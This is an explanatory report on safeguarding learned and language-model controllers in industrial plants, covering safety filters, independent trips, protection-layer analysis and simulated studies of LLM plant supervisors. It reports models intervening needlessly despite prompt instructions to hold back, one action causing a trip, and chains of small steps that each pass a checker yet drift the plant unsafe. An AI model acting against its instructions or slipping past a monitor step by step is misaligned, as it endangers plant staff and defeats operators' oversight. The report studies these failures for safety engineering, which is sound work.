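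Schöning and colleagues consider it easy to provide a fallback controller but hard to set when the system switches to it. Suppose the level in a tank must stay below 5 metres, the learned controller can make it rise by at most 0.4 metres a minute, the monitor checks it once a minute, and the fallback controller needs half a minute to shut the inlet. The level could rise 0.4 metres between checks and another 0.2 metres while the inlet closes. The monitor therefore has to switch at 4.4 metres, and the learned controller cannot use the space above that.

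In a reactor, the equivalent of those 4.4 metres is the edge of the region of attraction, the set of conditions from which the safe controller can still recover. Engineers usually cannot calculate this region exactly, so they certify a smaller one, and the monitor takes control from the learned controller earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this unnecessary intervention by keeping several safe controllers and choosing among them as conditions change. They developed the method for mobile robots, which can often stop when something goes wrong, but a safe controller in a plant may have to keep a reaction cool for hours.

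Shielding is a related method that enforces rules about the order of events, such as a rule that a burner may not light until air has blown through the furnace for five minutes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes how a shield monitors the controller's actions and corrects any that would break a rule. A shield does not prevent unsafe actions that its rules allow.

Engineers can also decide before installation whether a policy should run. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that approves a policy, rejects it, or abstains, in which case the plant stays on PID or MPC. The test concentrates its simulations on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, such as combinations of sensor noise and delay. The researchers tried it on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Of the policies it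 approved, 4.4 percent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative.

That is still about one bad approval in 23, and the guarantee is weaker, allowing up to a 10 percent chance of approving an unsafe policy. "Unsafe" here means failing in more than 5 percent of the specified scenarios, and a run can break its limits for a short time without counting as a failure. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate is typical of the policies used to calibrate the test. A team that trains a hundred policies and submits the best-looking one violates that assumption. The test could help screen out bad policies, but a plant would still need protection from the ones that pass.

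### Checking each move

Simplex replaces the whole controller when the process nears an unsafe state. A safety filter keeps the controller running and changes only the actions that would break a limit, by as little as possible.

One kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a quantity that stays positive while the process is safe. For the tank, it can be 5 minus the level in metres. The filter then limits how fast this remaining space may shrink:

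rise in level ≤ 0.1 × (5 − level) metres a minute

At 4.5 metres, the level may rise by at most 0.05 metres a minute. Over a floor of 2 square metres, that means inflow can exceed outflow by at most 0.1 cubic metres a minute. If the outflow is 1.0 cubic metre a minute, the maximum inflow is 1.1. If the learned controller proposes 1.3, the filter cuts it to 1.1, but it leaves a proposal of 1.05 unchanged. At 4.9 metres the maximum inflow is 1.02, and at 5 metres it equals the outflow, so a level that starts below 5 metres can never rise above 5 metres.

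In general, if h is the barrier function, the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α, here 0.1 per minute, sets how quickly the process may approach the limit. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which concerns automated laboratories, uses the same form for a chemical reactor, with h as the maximum safe temperature minus the actual one. The filter then has to predict how fast the reactor will heat up, so it needs a model of the heat from the reaction and the effect of the coolant. If the reaction releases more heat than the coolant can remove, no coolant flow satisfies the rule. Engineers have to find a barrier function for which a safe action always exists, which *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) calls the main challenge of the method.

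The tank calculation also assumed that the inflow can change instantly. If the inlet valve can reduce the flow by only 0.1 cubic metres a minute each minute, the filter has to look further ahead, as a predictive safety filter does. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes one designed for reinforcement learning. At each step, the filter searches for a backup plan that begins as close as possible to the proposed action, stays within every limit and ends in a condition that a known controller can keep safe. It then carries out the plan's first action, or continues with the last plan it found if the search fails.

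When the tank is at 4.5 metres and the controller proposes an inflow of 1.3, the backup plan is to hold that inflow for a minute and then lower it to 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The level would rise by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 metres and stop at 4.8, so the filter accepts the proposal. If the tank were already at 4.8 metres, the same plan would raise the level to 5.1, which is over the limit. The filter would therefore cut the inflow to about 1.23, which leaves just enough room for the level to stop rising before it passes the limit.

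All of this depends on the outflow staying at 1.0. If the pump downstream fails and the outflow stops while the inflow is 1.2, the valve needs twelve minutes to close, and the level rises by almost 4 metres in that time. Engineers can include such disturbances in the plan, but then they have to run the tank much emptier. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle smaller uncertainties by keeping the plan further inside the limits as the forecast becomes less certain. Their guarantee then holds with a chosen probability, provided the model's uncertainty estimate is right. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail, and they add a way for it to steer the process back within the limits after a violation.

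| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on output and rate | The command stays within a band | Every command in the band is safe in all conditions |
| Learning only recipe or PID settings | The familiar control structure remains | Every permitted combination of settings is safe |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Violations stay below an average or a probability | Training conditions match the plant |
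| Simplex | A simple controller takes over in time | The monitor measures correctly, and the simple controller can recover from there |
| Shielding | The controller does not break the listed rules | The list is complete and the readings are correct |
| Barrier function | The process does not cross the stated limit | The model and readings are correct, and a safe action always exists |
| Predictive filter | A safe backup plan is always available | Forecasts are right to within their stated uncertainty |

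### What filters cost

Filters slow the process near its limits. Without a filter, the learned controller could raise the tank level from 3 to 4.8 metres in four and a half minutes. Under the barrier rule, this takes at least 23 minutes. Changing α from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the minimum to about 6 minutes, but the filter acts later, which leaves less time to correct for a slow valve or an error in the model. A plant that earns more by running close to a limit gives up some of that income to keep a margin.

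Filters can also wear out valves, because they introduce chattering (rapid switching back and forth), as Jäger and colleagues note. A filter also has to finish its calculation before the next action is due. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version that approximates the calculation with a learned model. Engineers who need the speed would be using one learned component to check another, without the formal guarantee, which covers only the exact version.

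### Hazards outside the limits

A filter that protects one part of a plant can endanger another. Suppose the liquid entering the tank comes from a vessel of the same size, which receives 1.3 cubic metres a minute. As the filter reduces the flow into the tank, the rest stays in the upstream vessel. The level there rises by about 4 metres in half an hour, and the vessel may overflow even though the filter is working as specified.

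In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of failure mathematically. They show that a barrier filter can keep its stated limit while other variables in the system grow without bound, even when they would have stayed bounded without the filter. They also derive conditions that rule this out, which engineers can check if they have a good model of the whole system. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) reports that filters can also create new resting points or endless oscillations.

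A limit for the vessel upstream would be easy to add once somebody had thought of it, but other hazards are difficult to express as a limit on any one sensor. Brandner and Lucia's simulated reactor has a limit on its adiabatic temperature, the temperature its contents would reach if all the unreacted material reacted without cooling. A reactor can be at a normal temperature and still contain enough unreacted material to overheat if the cooling fails. A thermometer can't measure the adiabatic temperature, so the controller has to calculate it from the amounts of material inside, and an error in those amounts can hide the danger. A leaking flange or a worker in the wrong place may not appear in the controller's data at all.

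### Half a metre too low

In the barrier filter example, the tank's level sensor might instead read 0.5 metres low, showing 4.0 metres when the real level is 4.5. The learned controller always commands the maximum inflow.

| Minutes | Real level (m) | Sensor reading (m) | Inflow allowed (m³/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 4.76 | 4.26 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 5.28 | 4.78 | 1.04 |

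The level passes 5 metres after about seven minutes and continues towards 5.5. Every check succeeds because the filter's calculation is correct for the sensor reading it receives. A Simplex monitor or a predictive filter would make the same mistake if it used the same sensor.

Engineers can build a margin for measurement error into the filter, as *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) does. If they allow for an error of 0.1 metres, the filter treats a reading of 4.0 as 4.1. That would not be enough here, since the level would still rise towards 5.4. Allowing for 0.5 metres would work, but the top half-metre of the tank would then be unusable even when the sensor was right. No workable margin would have helped at Texas City, where the display showed 2.4 metres and the real level was 48. Wider margins can also make a controller erratic. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025)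 reports that very high robustness settings make the control action fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes.

This is why the plant still needs an independent safety instrumented system. A separate float switch at 4.8 metres, connected to its own shutoff valve, would stop the inflow after about three and a half minutes, when the faulty sensor still read 4.3 metres. The switch doesn't need a model of the tank or information from the controller.

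An independent shutdown switch protects a plant only if it works. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England. The tank had a gauge for the staff and an independent switch that was supposed to stop the filling automatically (Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, *Buncefield*). From about 3 a.m. the gauge showed an unchanging level, although petrol was still flowing in at 550 cubic metres an hour (Process Engineering, *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls*, 2006). The tank should have been full by 5:20. The switch was inoperable, so nothing stopped the filling or warned the control room (TWinFM, *Buncefield*, 2015), and the petrol overflowed and exploded.

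UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, records that investigators afterwards recommended automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. Separation alone would not have saved Tank 912, because its switch was already independent of the gauge. Staff also have to test a device that may sit unused for years.

### Multiplying the layers

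Engineers multiply the failure rates of such defences in a layers-of-protection analysis, or LOPA. With about 0.1 dangerous control failures a year, an operator who misses one in ten and a safety instrumented system that fails once in a hundred demands, the result is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. Now suppose a learned model estimates the tank's level, and this estimate controls the inlet and supplies the operator's display and alarm. If the model wrongly estimates a normal level, the operator has no reason to act. The operator's factor may then rise from 0.1 to 1, which would reduce the expected interval between accidents to 1,000 years. If the safety system also uses the faulty level signal, all the protection can fail at once.

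| | Separate layers | Operator relies on the controller's model | All three rely on one faulty signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operator fails | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety system fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Years between accidents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

In conventional LOPA, whether an alarm counts as protection already depends on what causes the hazard. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, gives the example of a vessel that can burst if it overfills. The high-level alarm comes from the level control loop, so it gets no credit against a failure of that loop. It does get credit, a factor of 0.1, against an operator's mistake while filling the vessel by hand, because the loop is then still measuring correctly.

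Beedle mainly objects that LOPA can be too pessimistic. If control loops really failed dangerously 0.1 times a year, a site with 200 loops would have such a failure every couple of weeks, which does not match experience. The objection is fair for PID loops, which have a record going back decades. Learned controllers have no comparable record, and a policy with a badly chosen penalty could cross its limit many times a year, so engineers cannot assume that 0.1 is cautious for them.

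Frequent excursions also change what engineers can assume about the safety system. HSE uses a probability of failure per demand for systems that have to act no more than once a year, and failures per hour for those that act more often. If a safety system starts tripping every month after a plant installs a learned controller, engineers can no longer rely on the old calculation.

Companies often fail to show that their protection layers are independent, even without AI. After the Buncefield explosion, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPA studies from British fuel storage sites, seven of them in detail. Many did not demonstrate independence, and the same level gauge or logic controller often seemed to be part of more than one layer. One study counted a gauge's failure as a cause of overfilling and then counted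 the alarm from that gauge as protection. Analysts also commonly put the probability that an operator would fail to respond at 0.1 without giving evidence for that figure.

A learned controller adds shared points of failure that are harder to find on a wiring diagram. Installing a second copy of a neural network to check the first protects against a broken computer, but both copies will make the same mistake when they receive the same unfamiliar readings, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, notes that experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to use different designs.

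Different designs help less if they have learned from the same data. If two networks each make a dangerous mistake in one case out of 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would be wrong in one case out of 10,000. But if a tenth of each network's mistakes come from a shared cause, both would be wrong in about one case out of 1,000.

A simulator can cause a learned controller and its safety filter to fail together. If engineers use the same one to train the controller, design the filter and test the two together, an error such as a simulated coolant valve that responds faster than the real one can go undetected at all three steps. Measuring the real valve's response would expose the error. A trip with its own sensor, set from the reactor's pressure rating, would give protection even if nobody took that measurement.

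## Can language models manage a plant when something goes wrong?

Safety filters and trips keep a process within its limits, but they do not fix a failed pump or a fouled condenser. An operator usually has to work out the cause from alarms, trends and drawings, then find a way to keep the plant running in time to prevent a trip. Conventional software can do this for faults that engineers foresaw. Researchers are now testing language models on unforeseen faults, because they can use the same written procedures and equipment descriptions as an operator. Honeywell's agents at Borouge have a similar purpose, but most of the detailed evidence comes from simulations.

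### Propose, check, carry out

Researchers generally keep the language model away from the valves. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, warn that it may name equipment that does not exist, propose an impossible action or ignore the limits of a pump. In their design, it only makes proposals:

1. Monitoring software detects a fault and summarises the state of the plant, adding relevant facts about the equipment.
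2. The language model reads the summary and proposes a new setpoint or a procedure, such as starting a standby pump.
3. A separate program, the checker, tests the proposal.
4. If the proposal passes, the ordinary controllers carry it out. If it fails, the model receives the reason and tries again.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, a conventional fallback takes over.

Suppose a reactor is getting hotter because its cooling valve has stuck nearly closed. A language model could propose lowering the temperature setpoint, which wouldn't help because the valve can't open any further, or reducing the feed, which would reduce the heat from the reaction. A symbolic checker compares a proposal with stored facts, such as which setpoints exist and what values they may take. It works almost instantly, but it would pass both proposals. A simulation checker copies the plant's current state into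 a digital twin, applies the change and calculates what follows. It would reject the setpoint change, but it takes longer, and the twin has to include the stuck valve.

Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model where rules already cover the faults, where there are only a few kinds of fault, or where the plant has to react within milliseconds.

### Staying in operation

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested language-model supervisors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that is unstable without control and has a recycle stream linking its reactor to the vessels downstream. The model received a summary whenever a new alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. It could change nine setpoints, switch on two parts of the conventional control system, run one of four prepared procedures,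 shut the plant down in an orderly way or do nothing.

Each episode lasted 48 simulated hours and began under reduced control, with only the basic loops running. Alhazmi had switched off the parts that correct the mix of reactants and that cut production when the pressure nears its trip limit. Real plants often run like this because an analyser is out of service or the staff have put the advanced loops in manual. Each of the 13 scenarios was repeated with three patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes. In 15 episodes reduced control alone ended in a trip, in another 15 the plant needed no help, and in the remaining 9 it had to change to a different product grade.

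Alhazmi also ran the same episodes with full conventional control and with a table of nine alarm-response rules. The rule table used the same summary, actions and checker as the language models.

| Supervisor | Episodes without a trip (of 39) | Needless interventions (of 15) | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reduced control) | 24 | 0 | 754 |
| None (full conventional control) | 39 | 0 | 1,123 |
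| Nine-rule table | 39 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 1,058 |

The models rescued almost every episode that was lost under reduced control, and so did nine simple rules. Full conventional control did as well and made more product, because it ran closer to the pressure limit. The models' rescues are less impressive because one of the permitted actions was to switch the missing controls back on. In a separate test without language models, Alhazmi tried a fixed response that switched on the part that cuts production at the first opportunity, whatever the cause. It prevented a trip in every scenario of all five types of disturbance Alhazmi lists.

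The models were much better than the rules at identifying the cause. By the end of an episode, Sonnet-5 at high effort had the right diagnosis in 26 of 39 cases, compared with 3 for the rule table. It was right on its first attempt in only 10, and it sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis later. A correct diagnosis could help the crew repair the fault even when it does not change the immediate response.

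In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated equipment failures as well as disturbances. Their hypothetical plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. Each of the 20 scenarios contains one to three faults, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads too low. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With an agent and some form of checking, that number fell to between 5 and 8 for three of the four language models.

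That is a large improvement, but the baseline is easy to beat because, without an agent, nobody in the simulation starts the standby pump when the main one fails. An operator would start it, and a simple automatic switch could too. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test a rule table like Alhazmi's, so their results cannot show how many of the rescues needed a language model.

In four scenarios, the condenser at the top of the column lost most of its cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz searched the permitted actions and found no single one that would keep the plant within its limits. A combination might have worked. If not, the best an agent or an operator could do was to shut down in a controlled way or call for help, which would earn no credit on a benchmark that counts every stop as a failure.

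### Acting when nothing needs doing

Across Alhazmi's four model configurations, the models acted in 40 of the 60 episodes where no action was called for, despite instructions in the prompt to show restraint. The summary also included a six-hour forecast of what would happen if the model did nothing, which was exact in these experiments.

One of the 40 interventions caused a trip, in an episode that reduced control would have survived. The models prevented a trip in 59 of the 60 dangerous episodes. If both rates held in practice, a plant with more than about 59 harmless disturbances for every dangerous one would trip more often with the models than without them. One trip is far too little evidence for a reliable rate, but the calculation shows why models should intervene sparingly in a plant where most disturbances correct themselves.

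*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in a simulated mixing unit with five kinds of fault, including a worn pump. GPT-4o-mini always switched on the pumps and valves that the recovery required. But when the main pump was worn, the model also switched on that pump, which the chosen plan did not use, and only half of the runs succeeded. The newer GPT-4.1-mini did not make this mistake.

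Alhazmi suggests a rule outside the model that blocks any action as long as the forecast without that action looks acceptable. But in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, a system with a cautious version of the rule ran without handing over to an operator only 41 percent of the time, down from 100 percent without the rule.

### Reaching a target and holding it

Unlike these two studies, *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) compared a language model with MPC, using Skogestad's standard simulation of a distillation column. The targets were 99 percent light component in the top product and 1 percent in the bottom product. Every five minutes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash could change these targets, and linear MPC then adjusted the flows to reach them. In the comparison runs, the same kind of MPC worked with fixed targets.

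Rosenthal tested 16 combinations of feed rate and composition that differed from normal conditions, and added up the error over an hour. When the column started far from its targets, the 95th-percentile error across runs was about a third as large with the language model as with MPC alone. When the column started on target and the feed then changed, the error with the language model was about ten times as large as with MPC alone.

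The first result is plausible because linear models are unreliable far from normal conditions, and choosing intermediate targets can help. But about 416 of the model's 800 runs at this task collapsed, so the comparison may partly reflect which runs finished. With a second model, Nemotron-3-Super, 767 of 800 collapsed. Rosenthal did not test a nonlinear MPC, or one that switches between several linear models, either of which might have done as well without a language model.

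The second result has a simpler explanation. When the feed changes, the supervisor should leave the targets alone and let MPC correct for the change. In 6 of 10 runs under one set of conditions, the language model moved the targets to follow the drifting product, as if the new composition were the goal. In one run, the light component in the bottom product, which should have been 1 percent, was rising toward 69 percent.

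The prompt had told the model to minimise the error without making clear that the original targets were fixed. When Rosenthal added one instruction to clarify this, the failure went from 6 in 10 runs to none, and the worst error under those conditions fell from 11.46 to 0.126. Much of the tenfold disadvantage may therefore come from one ambiguous instruction, although Rosenthal tested the new wording on only one disturbance and at three operating points. The second model had also received the ambiguous prompt, and its error was only about twice that of MPC.

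### What the summary contains

A language-model supervisor depends on its summary much as a PID loop depends on its sensor. Alhazmi's summary includes quantities calculated from the measurements, such as the time left before a limit:

time to limit = distance to the limit ÷ rate of approach

The reactor normally runs at a pressure of about 2,705 kPa and trips at 3,000 kPa. If the pressure is rising from its normal level by 50 kPa an hour, the summary gives the time left before a trip as 5.9 hours (295 ÷ 50). If the trend is too small to distinguish from noise, the summary describes the pressure as stable.

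The first version of the summary gave the distance to every safety limit in this way, but it listed the product target and the measured product only as separate numbers. In one scenario the target changed from 54 to 40 percent. Sonnet-5 did nothing in any of the three episodes, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target, almost the full 14-point change. Alhazmi then added the difference between target and measurement to the summary. The model switched on the right controls in all three episodes, and the error fell to 0.2 points.

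The model already had both numbers and only needed to subtract one from the other. The result is encouraging because engineers can supply such a difference once they know it matters, but it is also worrying because an unfamiliar fault may show up in a quantity that nobody thought to calculate.

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) reports a similar result from a real installation in Korea, an industrial air-handling system that dries air for a test chamber. Four language models were given recorded situations from the plant to interpret. They avoided the most tempting mistake about 20 percentage points more often when they also had a text about the plant's sensors, the sensors' known faults and the lessons of past incidents. One lesson was that a status signal could show normal operation while the drying unit was cycling abnormally. The models used these lessons when the text included them,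 but seldom when they had to search for them in the operators' journal.

### Safe steps, unsafe sequences

Alhazmi's checker simulated each proposal for six hours. It rejected any action that would cause a trip when doing nothing would not, or would bring a trip forward by more than six minutes. It also rejected actions that reduced an already small pressure or temperature margin. Three of the 156 episodes with a language model still ended in a trip, even though every action carried out in them had passed this check.

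All three trips involved the level in the stripper, the vessel that purifies the product:

- Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a change in feed composition for a sticking valve. It changed vessel levels four times before switching on the right controls, and the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model diagnosed the problem correctly and avoided the trip.
- GLM-5.2 took five actions between hours 4.0 and 9.6 against a disturbance that needed none. The stripper drained, and the plant tripped at hour 16.5.
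- GLM-5.2 diagnosed another disturbance correctly at hour 6, then switched half an hour later to a loss of feed that had not happened. Its changes to the setpoints overfilled the stripper at hour 22.0.

In the second case, the trip came almost seven hours after the last action, so even the simulation of that action ended before the trip. A longer simulation would help, but the method has another weakness because it compares each action with doing nothing from the present state, and that baseline already includes any damage from earlier actions.

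One of Vyas and Mercangöz's checkers measures the safety margin as 1 in normal operation and 0 at a limit, and rejects any plan that lowers the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. Five actions in a row that each lower the margin by 0.19 would all pass and leave a margin of only 0.05. A separate rule rejects plans that would cross the limit within 30 minutes, so the checker could refuse the sixth action, but by then there would be little room for an ordinary disturbance.

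The targets in Rosenthal's column drifted in the same gradual way. Rosenthal's checker, or gate, simulates each proposal for 30 minutes and tests it against nine limits. The first small moves away from the proper target passed all nine. Later ones would have crossed a limit, so the gate replaced them with the last target it had accepted. This reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.46 to 0.77. But the last accepted target had already drifted, so the gate held the column at the wrong target, and no run that Rosenthal examined returned fully to the specification within the hour.

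Alhazmi recommends that checkers simulate whole sequences of actions, and that they compare the plant's measured response to earlier actions with the predicted response and hand over to an operator if the two diverge. Joo and Kim's plant also uses a simpler defence, which limits how far an agent may move a setpoint in an hour and in total. A limit on the total could stop a slow drift without a simulation, but engineers would have to make it loose enough to allow a real change of target.

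### A limit in the wrong place

Rosenthal's gate blocked 590 proposals in its main trial, 534 of them because of one setup mistake. The gate's upper limit on purity was 99 percent, the same as the target for the top product.

If a tank's setpoint and maximum level are both 2 metres, any controller that holds the level there will sometimes be a millimetre over, and a strict checker will count that as a violation. The same thing happened in Rosenthal's column, where MPC settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above 99 percent after several of the feed changes. The gate tolerated only 0.0001 points, so it blocked the original specification and most of what the language model proposed.

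| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong target with the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier accepted target | 51 |

Of the 51 runs that ended this way, 50 were at a low feed rate where the language model was behaving well. The simulated purity passed 99 percent within six seconds, so the gate rejected the first proposal in every run, before any disturbance had occurred. A product 0.05 points too pure is not dangerous, but the gate's rejections made the column impossible to operate.

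At least 262 of the 318 useful corrections came from the misplaced limit, because the other limits accounted for only 56 of all the blocks. In three of the five scenarios under normal conditions, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run and kept the original target. The error was no higher than without the gate because the gate had effectively removed the language model from the loop.

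Rosenthal proposes fixing this by setting the target slightly inside the limit. In this column, a gap of 0.1 percentage points would exceed every offset Rosenthal measured, but the paper does not test it. Engineers who add a checker to an existing plant could easily repeat the mistake of setting the target exactly on a limit, because that is often where a plant makes the most money.

### When is checking worth it?

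The three studies seem to disagree about whether a checker helps. Alhazmi removed it from the episodes with Sonnet-5 at high effort, and all 39 still ended without a trip. When it was in place, the checker had rejected only 3 proposals in 468 decisions, all for slightly exceeding the permitted step size. In the whole study, the simulation vetoed two proposals, both in an episode that tripped anyway.

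Vyas and Mercangöz compared four ways of checking a language model's proposed action against having no check. In the first, the same model assessed the proposal in a second call. In the second, the proposal was simulated for 30 minutes. The third used a set of fixed checks. To pass them, the model had to complete a record that cited measurements as evidence, named the hazard and showed that the procedure allowed the action. The fourth combined the fixed checks with a simulation.

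| Plant stops in 20 scenarios | No check | Language-model judge | Simulation | Fixed checks | Fixed checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding only on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

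For three of the four models, checking made little difference when the agent acted only on new events. The number 7 probably appears so often because almost every combination failed in the same seven scenarios, four with lost cooling and three with a leaking drum. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance.

Checking helped more when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as a fault lasted, because it had more opportunities to do harm. In the leaking-drum scenario, for example, the unchecked agent responded to the falling level by lowering the level setpoint, so the controller drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. The simulation checker instead reduced the feed and the demand for liquid from the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

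The effect is largest for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose stops fell from 13 to 7 with fixed checks but rose to 15 with a language-model judge. A judge that is a copy of the same model is likely to share its errors. The success of the fixed checks is more surprising, because they do not predict what an action will do. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing without checks, but with fixed checks it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Filling in the record probably led the model to an action it would otherwise have missed, since blocking bad actions cannot explain the improvement in these scenarios. However, Vyas and Mercangöz could not separate this effect from other differences between the setups.

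The results conflict less than they first appear to. A checker can help most when the model is weak, has unclear instructions or acts often, and when the harm appears within the simulated period. Alhazmi's main model rarely proposed a step that was harmful on its own, partly because the list of permitted actions allowed few such steps. The remaining trips came from slow sequences, which the checker could not prevent.

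### Seconds, minutes and a paused plant

Vyas, Gill and colleagues timed their agents on the mixing unit and a simulated stirred-tank reactor. A call to a language model took two to three seconds on average, and a whole run, with several calls, simulation and checking, took between 33 and 52 seconds. On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck, GPT-4o-mini found an acceptable set of setpoints in only 4 of 10 runs before it used up its attempts.

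A decision time of less than a minute is fast enough for a process that changes over many minutes but, as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, too slow for anything that needs a response in milliseconds. The time also depends heavily on the model, the computer and the checker. In the acetone plant, GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds per decision without a check and 118 seconds with a simulation check. Mistral 7B, which ran on a local computer, took 405 seconds with a simulation check.

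Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent worked, so these delays did not affect their results, but they would have mattered on a running plant. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column failed, the plant stopped 6.9 minutes later if nobody intervened. In a separate test, the monitoring software needed about two minutes to confirm such a failure. Mistral then took almost seven minutes on average, so it would have reached a decision about two minutes after the plant stopped. GPT-5 nano with fixed checks took 28 seconds and would have decided well before the stop. Alhazmi let the plant run for three minutes before each action took effect, which is more realistic, but the delay was the same however long the model took.

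### From the simulator to a plant

The simulation checkers in all three studies used perfect copies of the simulated plant. Alhazmi's started from the exact values of all 50 internal variables and included the disturbance under way, information a real plant could not supply. Alhazmi intended this as a best case, so that nobody could blame the models' failures on a bad forecast, but the results may overstate how well the rescues would work in a real plant. When Alhazmi removed the disturbance information in the small pilot, the system handed over to an operator for about 15 percent of the time.

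The problem is worse for faults that nobody has foreseen, which are the main reason for using a language model. Vyas and colleagues point out that a digital twin can test an action only against faults that somebody has modelled. If a pipe has an unknown leak, the twin will calculate the action's effect on a plant with no leak.

None of these experiments had human operators handle the same episodes, so they cannot show whether a model that intervenes needlessly in two-thirds of harmless episodes is worse than tired operators on a night shift. Nor can they show how its failure rate compares with the one in ten that HSE assumes for operators in a well-designed system.

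There is a little evidence from real equipment. Joo and Kim tested their models on recorded situations and also let agents change setpoints on the running air-handling plant. A fixed program checked every command against a list of permitted setpoints, their ranges and the limits on change, and checked whether a person had recently intervened. In 12 of 14 live runs, the agents brought the controlled quantity into its target range. This shows that a language model can work through a restricted interface on industrial equipment. The live runs did not test how it responds to a fault, because the fault diagnoses all used recorded data. An air dryer also has no reaction that can run away while the model generates its answer.

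## What is different about power grids?

A power grid stores very little energy between its generators and its customers, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. A tank's controller, by contrast, has minutes to respond because liquid accumulates in the tank. A fault on a grid can also affect people hundreds of kilometres away, because all the generators on the grid work as one electrical system.

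### How fast the frequency falls

The generators in conventional power stations turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 50 Hz in Europe. If one station fails, the others briefly make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation. They slow down, and the frequency falls. This resistance to a change in speed is called inertia. Engineers measure it by the inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which the energy of rotation could supply the system's full output. Just after the loss,

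fall in frequency per second = 50 × lost power ÷ (2 × H × system size)

If a 30 GW system loses 1.5 GW when H is 5 seconds, the frequency falls by 50 × 1.5 ÷ (2 × 5 × 30) = 0.25 Hz a second. With an H of 2 seconds, it falls by 0.63 Hz a second. Solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics and have no heavy rotor turning in step with the grid, so inertia tends to decline as they replace conventional power stations.

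Suppose the grid starts to disconnect customers automatically at 49 Hz. If nothing else responded, the frequency would reach that level in 4 seconds with the higher inertia and in 1.6 seconds with the lower. Local controllers at power stations and batteries have to act within that time. Most use a simple proportional rule. For example, a 100 MW battery that gives its full output when the frequency is 0.5 Hz too low gives 20 MW when the frequency is 0.1 Hz too low. The battery needs only its own frequency reading, not a message from a control room.

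An operator cannot respond in 1.6 seconds, and neither could the language-model agents that Vyas, Gill and colleagues timed, which took at least half a minute for a whole run. A small neural network could respond that quickly, but its decision would take effect before anyone could review it, so engineers would have to establish beforehand that the network was safe.

### Voltage and overloaded lines

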